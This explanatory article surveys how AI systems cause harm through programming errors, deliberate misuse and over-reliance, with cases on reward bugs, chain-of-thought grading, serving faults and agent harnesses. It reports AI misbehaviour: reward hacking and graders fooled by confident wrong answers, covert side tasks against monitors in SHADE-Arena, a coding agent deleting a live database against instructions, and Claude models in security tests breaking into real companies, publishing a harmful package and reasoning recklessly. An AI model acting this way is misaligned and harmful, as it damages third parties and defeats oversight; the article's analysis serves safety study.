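# Dangers of misusing and over-trusting AI: programming errors, deliberate misuse and deference to machine advice

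## Three routes from an AI system to harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people without having any aim of their own. The harm can come from programming error, when a programmer makes a mistake in the software; deliberate misuse, when someone uses a system to defraud, hack or harass; or over-reliance, when people follow a system's wrong advice. Often more than one of these contributes to a single event. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the system, so safety depends a good deal on how well people do that.

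Harm has a fairly broad meaning here. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches rights or legal duties, or damages property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from that definition, which covers both direct and indirect harm. Indirect harm matters for over-reliance because in those cases a person takes the last step before the harm occurs.

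### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Engineers build a network of connected units, and a training program adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the network gets an example wrong, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Because the model's behaviour isn't written out as rules, nobody can open a finished model and find the line of code that makes it refuse a claim. Programming errors in the everyday sense are mostly in the ordinary code that trains and runs the model.

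After the first round of learning, developers refine a model by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. The scores come from a part of the training code called the reward function, which may be a short program that checks a sum or a second model that imitates human ratings. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even if the developers didn't intend it. Ezell and colleagues point out that if users rate agreeable answers above correct ones, training can push a model towards flattery.

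A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. It requests an action, receives the result, and continues from there. The software that makes this possible is called the harness, though some writers call it a "scaffold". Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, traces the word "harness" to the gear that channels an animal's strength in a chosen direction, and separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites and databases the agent acts on. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" has no single definition and settles on "everything the model needs and does not itself supply".

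The harness can matter as much as the model. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of a set of programming problems when it answered directly and 95.1% when software let it work in repeated rounds, which was better than its successor, GPT-4, did when answering directly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, concludes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and harness together. Finding out why an agent failed also means examining both.

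### Where the fault lies, and who meant harm

Two questions separate the routes: where does the fault lie, and did anyone intend harm?

A programming error causes harm that nobody intended, through a fault in software that people wrote or set up. This route includes misconfiguration, a wrong setting in otherwise sound code. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "malfunction" for any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. That includes a model inventing a court case, even though no programmer made a coding error. Such inventions do harm mostly when somebody acts on them, which makes over-reliance part of the cause.

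In deliberate misuse, the fault lies in a person's purpose, and the software may work perfectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. This is a little narrow, because someone other than the user can also misuse a system, for example by hiding instructions in an email that another person's agent will read (prompt injection). The broader sense, using an AI system on purpose to cause harm, covers both cases.

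Over-reliance is harder to pin down because it depends on both the person and the system. It occurs when a person follows or trusts a system more than its accuracy on the task warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is something people do, usually without intending to, rather than a feeling of trust. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to see the problem. It also reports a common definition under which anyone who adopts a wrong output has over-relied. That seems too strict. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and its user could not do better by checking, following it is sensible, even on the occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Accuracy on the particular task is a better standard, though somebody must first measure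 it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models check the 1,339 entries then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for over-reliance. All three labelled 147 of them, about 11%, as cases of over-reliance. The researchers instructed the models to exclude malicious use and cases where a system simply made an error, which roughly matches the division used here. The figure is rough. When one of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, without seeing the models' votes, the two sets of labels agreed in 78. The database also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

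### Two meanings of "misuse"

The word "misuse" has a second meaning, older than the current debate about AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and an engineer who studied how people work with automatic equipment, sorted the subject under four words:

- Use: people switch automation on or off by choice. Trust, workload and risk all influence the choice, and individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict.
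- Misuse: people rely on automation too much, and so fail to monitor it or make biased decisions.
- Disuse: people neglect automation that would have helped them.
- Abuse: designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for what this does to the performance of the people involved. The operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

These terms describe how people and equipment work together, and none of them implies malice. "Abuse" here means a careless decision made long before anything goes wrong. Parasuraman and Riley held that such abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, which shifts some of the blame from the operator to the people who designed the operator's job.

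They explain that false alarms commonly cause disuse (now called under-reliance), and that designers produce false alarms when they set a detector's sensitivity without considering how rare its target is. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent, and buys a detector that flags 18 of the 20 along with 5% of the honest claims. It will flag 499 honest claims, so only 18 of its 517 flags, about one in 29, will be right. A clerk who works through a few dozen of them will probably learn to ignore the detector, even when it is right.

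In AI policy, "misuse" nearly always means malicious use. Shah and colleagues use it this way, while Ibrahim and colleagues, who approach the subject partly from human factors, interpret the 1997 term "misuse" as over-reliance. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies have little in common. A developer can restrict a fraudster's access, watch for suspicious requests and train the model to refuse, but none of these measures helps an honest clerk who approves a wrong recommendation. From here on, "misuse" alone means deliberate misuse, and over-reliance is called over-reliance even where an older work would have called it misuse.

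### One refused claim, step by step

An invented case shows how the routes can combine. The law gives income support to families who earn less than €2,400 a month. A programmer setting up a new AI system at the benefits office enters the limit as €2,040. The harness copies this limit into the model's instructions together with each family's papers. A couple with two children and a monthly income of €2,150 apply to renew their support. The model compares the two numbers, recommends refusal and writes a clear paragraph of reasons. A clerk with sixty files to finish that day reads the paragraph and approves the refusal, and the family's payments stop.

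The fault in this example is one wrong number in the software around the model. Refusal is the right answer if the limit is €2,040, and a more capable model would also recommend it unless it flagged that the number disagreed with the statute. Until someone corrects the number, the software will recommend refusal for every family that earns between €2,040 and €2,400, whereas a clerk who misremembered the limit would wrong only a few families.

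| Step | What can go wrong | What could stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer enters the limit | Programming error: a mistyped number. Misuse: an insider lowers it on purpose | A trial run with invented families for whom the right answer is known |
| Family's papers enter the system | Misuse: forged payslips, or hidden text that tells the model to approve | Confirming the income with the tax office |
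| Model recommends refusal | A sound inference from a wrong limit, or a misread payslip | Comparing the refusal rate with last year's |
| Clerk approves | Over-reliance: the clerk accepts the reasons without looking further | Looking up the limit and the payslip before reading the recommendation |
| Payments stop | Over-reliance again, if the appeals officer trusts the same screen | An appeal to someone who works from the law and the original papers |

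The checks in the right-hand column are not equally good. The trial run is cheap and comes before anyone loses money. The clerk's check works only if the clerk has something to compare the recommendation with. If the screen shows only the model's summary, which contains the same wrong limit, even a conscientious clerk will approve the recommendation. A clerk who also has the payslip may still approve it because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. An appeal comes after the family has lost money, and they may miss several months' rent before it succeeds. It is also of little use where officials treat the computer's record as fact, as British courts did when they convicted branch managers in the Post Office Horizon case.

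This clerk was surely over-relying on the system if its limit was printed on a card beside the keyboard. But if the clerk had sixty files to handle and only a summary to go on, much of the fault lies with whoever arranged the work, and Parasuraman and Riley would have called that arrangement abuse.

### Unwanted aims and mixed causes

Much writing on AI safety concerns a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not want. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by confidently giving an answer that it has grounds to treat as false. They call it a mistake when the system does not know that harm will follow, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The wrong threshold at the benefits office is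 also a mistake in this sense.

They then set mistakes aside because they think testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. But by severe harm they mean harm to humanity at large. A thousand families wrongly refused support would not come close to counting, so this judgement is little reassurance about ordinary programming errors.

The border between these dangers is not sharp. Shah and colleagues stretch "knowingly" to include biases that a model has absorbed in training, and a badly written reward function can cause a model to absorb them. In that case, the programming error causes the unwanted aim. Distinguishing the dangers is still useful because a remedy for one may worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning models with human goals plausibly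 raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for something terrible. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this trade-off.

Real incidents rarely have a single cause. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from aviation, and look for causes in how developers built an agent, the situation it worked in, and how it handled the task. A successful prompt injection, for example, involves both misuse by an attacker who plants the text and a software weakness in the harness that fails to screen it.

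*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far to test such causes, collects 253 reported incidents with AI agents. Of the 72 incidents in its analysis that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard. This does not show that misuse is rare, because the collection covers only events in which an agent acted through a tool. It would leave out a swindler who has a chatbot write letters. Where a report gave several causes, Wang and colleagues recorded only the one closest to the agent's decision, so their categories hide some of the cases in which causes combined. News reports can also give the wrong cause. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion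 to human error.

Wang and colleagues' main example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The agent had a task that seemed to call for a database change, credentials for the live system, and a development setup that shared its database with the live site. The researchers rebuilt the situation offline and ran current models in it. With the shared database, the models wiped the live records in about half the runs. When the researchers replaced it with a temporary database and changed nothing else, the records survived all 15 runs.

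## Programming errors in the software that trains and runs AI models

The mistyped income limit at the benefits office was a fault in the harness, the software around the model, while the model itself was sound. A model also depends on training code and on serving code, which runs the finished model on a company's computers and picks the words of each answer. A mistake in training code changes the model's weights, and the model keeps what it learned from bad scores even after someone corrects the code. Mistakes in serving code or the harness don't change the weights, so the bad answers stop once engineers fix them.

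### A reversed sign

An early case comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to write text that people liked. Raters compared samples of its writing, and a second model that learned to predict their ratings supplied the reward. While reorganising the code, somebody on the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Take two possible replies, a friendly one rated +2 and an obscene one rated −3:

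- Correct sign: the friendly reply scores +2 and the obscene reply −3, so training makes friendly replies more common.
- Flipped sign: the friendly reply scores −2 and the obscene reply +3, so training makes obscene replies more common.

Once the sign flips, the highest score belongs to the text that people rated lowest.

A flipped reward would usually have produced gibberish, because the score also included a penalty (the "KL penalty") that grew as the model's writing moved away from natural language. If a string of nonsense has a rating of −1 and a penalty of 5, its correct score is −1 − 5 = −6. Reversing the whole score gives the nonsense +6, well above the obscene reply. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty was presumably reversed twice and came out as intended. The nonsense then scores 1 − 5 = −4, below the obscene reply's +3.

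That is roughly what happened. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Clearer instructions to the raters made the bug select the forbidden text more reliably. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run that had gone wrong, just as any worker on Toyota's assembly line can stop it by pulling the Andon cord.

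That model was obviously broken, but faults in reward functions are often much subtler, because the sign can be right while the function rewards the wrong thing. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it screens training tasks for such loopholes but did not catch every faulty task before training on it. It also tested its monitoring of training with realistic examples of "reward hacks", in which a model gets a high score without doing the job properly. The monitoring reliably caught about 90% of them. It missed some cases where a model did only the part of the task that would be scored, and one where a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. Rewarding confident wrong answers is particularly risky if people will later rely on the model's advice.

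### Reasoning text that reached the reward function

Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers search it for signs that a model is cheating or pursuing an aim it shouldn't have. The search is informative only if training has not rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks innocent.

Suppose a model has to repair a program, and writes in its reasoning that the tests are too hard and that it will delete them. If the reward function receives this text and penalises it, training may teach the model either to stop deleting tests or to stop writing about it, since both raise its score. Reasoning that looks innocent is then weaker evidence of good behaviour, because a model that still cheats might produce it too.

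Anthropic tries to keep reasoning text away from its reward functions for this reason. It disclosed in its risk report that a technical error let the text reach those functions in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a training task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

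The damage from this error depends on how the reward code used the text. A short program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same score with or without the reasoning. But in some cases the text went to preference models, which imitate human judgements of quality and could well give a lower score for an admission of cheating. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

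One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task to complete without being caught by a monitor. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Greater general ability explains this rise at least as well as the programming error does, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and never succeeded in these runs.

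Anthropic's defence is partly that it never trusted reasoning text very far. It has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning, and relies on the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. As support, it reports a test, limited to mathematics, in which Mythos Preview solved problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning, so the model was not hiding useful information in its exact wording.

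The critics were more worried about how the error got through. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one had exposed reasoning text in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures then. It estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable check on new training tasks would have taken a couple of weeks to build. It suspects that many teams were writing training tasks in parallel with nobody responsible for checking them all, though it calls this wild speculation.

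Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview does not rely heavily on reasoning text, so protecting that text was not a top priority. It does not consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than these accidents. The remaining criticism is of Anthropic's process, and it seems fair, because a company cannot be sure what its safety tests measure if it is unsure what its reward functions receive.

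### What a sample of 100 would have found

Redwood's simplest proposal is for somebody to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If a fault is present in a share p of episodes, and the reader recognises it every time, the chance of finding it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the two errors at Anthropic this gives:

- A fault in 8% of episodes: 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%.
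- A fault in 0.01% of episodes: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

Reading 36 samples would have given a 95% chance of finding the larger fault. About the same chance of finding the smaller one would have required 30,000 samples. Even a reader who overlooked half the instances of the larger fault would have had a 98% chance of spotting at least one in 100 samples.

These odds depend on drawing samples from the whole of training. The fault affected only three kinds of task, so a reader who sampled only ordinary coding problems would have missed it. The reader would also need to know that reasoning text does not belong there, and Redwood thinks miscommunication may have contributed to the fault. A program is better than a reader at finding rare faults. It can take a finished episode, change only the reasoning text, and test whether the score changes.

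OpenAI built an automatic scan for this kind of fault and found that some of its graders had received reasoning text. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the relevant attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that serious damage was unlikely. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training.

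Redwood Research mostly agreed, but explained why small effects are hard to rule out. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so comparing them could easily miss a 1% effect of the reasoning text. A training run of this size may also turn a very weak pressure into a lasting habit. If the model mentioned a dangerous aim in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the overall measure hardly changed. Redwood tentatively estimated a chance of about 3% that training had suppressed something like this.

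The effects of faulty reward code may persist after the code is corrected. Anthropic begins training its new models partly on reasoning transcripts from older ones, and OpenAI sometimes trains on the output of earlier models too. A habit of leaving things out could therefore pass to a model whose own training had no such fault.

### Three serving bugs in one summer

A trained model still needs software to run it. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every option, and the serving code selects one. Errors in this code can make a good model produce bad text.

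Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September of that year. The first began on 5 August, when the serving software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the person's next request would probably go there too, so a few people had repeated problems while most noticed nothing.

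Misrouting was less common on the other platforms that offered Sonnet 4. It peaked at 0.18% of the model's requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault was a misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated programs contained obvious syntax errors. The misconfiguration affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

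The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to two other models. It took several steps to do its damage:

1. To avoid nonsense, the serving code keeps only the likeliest tokens, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks one of those at random. It therefore has to rank tokens by probability, and because the model runs on many chips at once, the ranking has to combine figures from all of them.
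2. The model computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation could then disagree about which token came first. For illustration, a probability of 0.3004 rounds to about 0.3008 at 16 bits. If one operation sets a cut-off at the rounded figure and another compares the unrounded figure with it, the likeliest token falls below the line and disappears.
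3. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes vanished when the model was set to choose it every time. They added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025 they rewrote the selection code to cure the mismatch in precision. Believing that they had dealt with the root cause, they removed the workaround.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in an operation called "approximate top-k", which finds the most probable tokens quickly by accepting small errors among the unlikely ones. For some combinations of workload and model settings, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the likeliest token.

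Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, after finding that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow.

Removing the workaround is the most instructive step because it shows that a patch nobody fully understands may be masking more than one problem. The engineers were repairing a real fault, which they had diagnosed correctly but incompletely.

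### Three changes to the harness

In the spring of 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse. This time Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to the harness, the company's agent software. The models' weights had not changed, and developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

One of the three changes was deliberate. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from "high" to "medium", because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting had given only slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, and the company added notices to tell them so, but most kept the default. After complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

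The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. An agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it edited a file or ran a command. The company saves money on the next request by storing recent conversations in a temporary cache. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity, and the whole conversation then has to be processed again. Engineers decided to shorten such conversations by clearing the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

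The code kept clearing the agent's older reasoning on every later turn, so after one long break the agent kept only its most recent block of reasoning for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning for the current task. It carried on working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. Each deletion also meant that the conversation no longer matched the cache, so a change intended to cut costs probably raised them. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some people ran through their usage allowances unusually fast.

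This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of the separate parts and of the whole system, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug and does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use. The extra code probably mattered too, because the bug arose from the interaction between the agent's memory, the interface to the model and the reasoning feature. A reviewer that saw only one of these could easily find nothing wrong.

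The third change was a two-sentence instruction in plain English, which Anthropic added on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a wider set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Plain-English instructions in a harness can do as much damage as code, so they need the same testing.

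### What kinds of mistakes agent software contains

Incidents at one company might be unusual. Three studies from 2026 categorized much larger collections of bugs in agent software and found that most were fairly ordinary.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 repaired bugs in five frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. General programming mistakes caused 52% of them, most often a failure to handle a special case. Faults specific to agents caused another 22%, and wrong documentation or incompatible software versions caused most of the rest. In one agent-specific case, the instructions for a "manager" agent gave the wrong name for a setting, so the manager could not hand work to its helpers. In another, a framework sent several sets of system instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that responded only to the last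 set. A safety rule in an earlier set would have had no effect.

For *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,268 bug reports and code samples from agents that developers built with such toolkits, chiefly from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. Faulty logic was the most common type of bug on both, at 23% on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 reports and repairs and sorted them into 34 types. The leading root cause, at 28%, was data in a form that the receiving component did not expect. Agents are prone to this because a language model's output varies, and the ordinary programs that receive it usually need an exact format. Changes in outside software that the agent depended on were the second most common cause, at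 22%.

| Collection | Commonest visible effect | Quieter failures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: five frameworks | Crash or error message, 54% | Software ignores a user's setting, 3.4% |
| Islam and colleagues: Stack Overflow | Crash, 61% | Task fails without any notice, 1.6% |
| Islam and colleagues: GitHub | Crash, 47% | Task fails without any notice, 5.6% |

Silent failures are more likely than crashes to hurt people who rely on the result, because a crash stops the work and prompts somebody to look. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who told one framework to run a job on four graphics processors, but the framework ignored the setting and used the ordinary processor. That user lost some time, but the consequences could be much worse if a framework ignored a setting that required human approval.

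The percentages for quiet failures are probably too low. All three collections depend on people noticing and reporting problems, and an error message makes both much easier. The higher share of quiet failures on GitHub fits this explanation, since people who ask for help on Stack Overflow usually have an error message to ask about, although the studies sampled the two sites differently. Shah, Morovati and colleagues also classified 47 of their 385 faults as poor handling of failures, which includes code that suppresses an error and continues running. One project, MindsDB, failed to report errors when a deletion went wrong.

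Developers do not always add a test to catch a bug if it returns after they fix it. Zhang and colleagues found that the code connecting frameworks to models had a quarter of all bugs, more than any other part, but developers added tests with only 47% of its fixes, compared with 66% for the code that coordinates agents. This may be because it is hard to write a pass-or-fail test when the correct output varies.

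### Why evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran evaluations during both periods of degraded performance, but they did not reveal the problems users were reporting, in large part because of chance variation. Suppose a company tests an agent that normally solves 80% of its tasks on 500 tasks, each a single request. Chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.8 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). A routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers would lower the score by only about 0.3 points. To distinguish that drop from chance, the company would need to run roughly 125,000 tasks before the fault began and as many after.

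At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the same fault would lower the score by more than six points, and 500 tasks would probably reveal it, but only if the tests ran at that hour and through the same routing as customers' requests. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would have missed the fault however many tasks it contained. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

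Anthropic found in 2025 that a model's ability to recover from mistakes also hides software faults. If a serving bug puts a stray Thai character into a program that an agent is writing, the program fails to run, and the agent reads the error message, removes the character and tries again. The evaluation records a success, and the only signs of the fault are the extra time and cost. A chatbot that answers a single question gets no error message or second attempt, so the same bug can do more harm there than the agent's score suggests. Counting failed steps as well as finished tasks would make such faults easier to find.

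Several faults at once are harder to diagnose than one. In 2025 each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately link the increase to a routine server change made that day. Privacy rules, though good, also made diagnosis harder, because the engineers often could not read the conversations that would have revealed the bugs.

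In both episodes the first useful warnings came from users, many of whom used the system every day and could tell that it had got worse. A family that receives only one letter from a benefits office would find such a fault harder to notice, because they have nothing to compare the letter with.

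## Wrong settings, excess permissions and faulty code when AI agents act

A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent can act on the answer itself. Suppose a benefits office let its software stop payments directly instead of sending recommendations to a clerk. A mistyped income limit could then cut off support to every affected family overnight, before anyone had reviewed their cases.

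An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't wipe the records, however badly it misjudges the task. Speed also affects whether anyone can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Developers can't test every sequence of steps beforehand, because they build agents to work out their own. An agent can ask for approval before each step, but that helps only while the user is still reading the requests. Some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent.

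### Security tests with an open internet connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to learn what a model could do for an attacker. It therefore runs them without the filters that normally block hacking, and this is safe only if the test network is sealed.

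The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

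Four models were involved, in seven runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what they did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
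- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, but one of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the firm's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising the company's name.
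- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command failed because of another misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's harness. The model later broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction saying it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of losing its target.

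Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, which accounted for six of the seven runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything.

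That review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. These runs included the Opus 4.6 incident from January, so some of the tests had internet access for about six months before anyone realised.

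Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search is more reassuring than the July one because it didn't depend on the company's beliefs about which tests had internet access. But it still relied on Claude to judge more transcripts than people could have read.

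### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their surroundings and an order to attack something. Their reasoning text repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise, and a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real, since test designers try to make targets realistic. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

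By September the company had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue ("biased reasoning") and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task ("recklessness"). It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The most worrying evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly identified the system as real in its reasoning text for only 1% of actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but seldom did so once it was pursuing a plan.

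The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It dropped that route completely only when a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

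Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It stated in its reasoning text that the company was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged the target from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a firm ban from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a sentence in the original instructions about what was off limits might well have been enough to prevent the problem.

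It is less clear that one sentence would have stopped Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when the researchers inserted it immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions. A limit stated at the start might work better than these reminders, because the model would not yet have committed to a plan, but relying on it for a whole day's work would be risky.

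The research model's good behaviour in July may have been mostly luck. In replays from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

There was still an operational fault, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But a similar case shows that the wrong setting can't be the whole explanation. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it tried to attack a real software project, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

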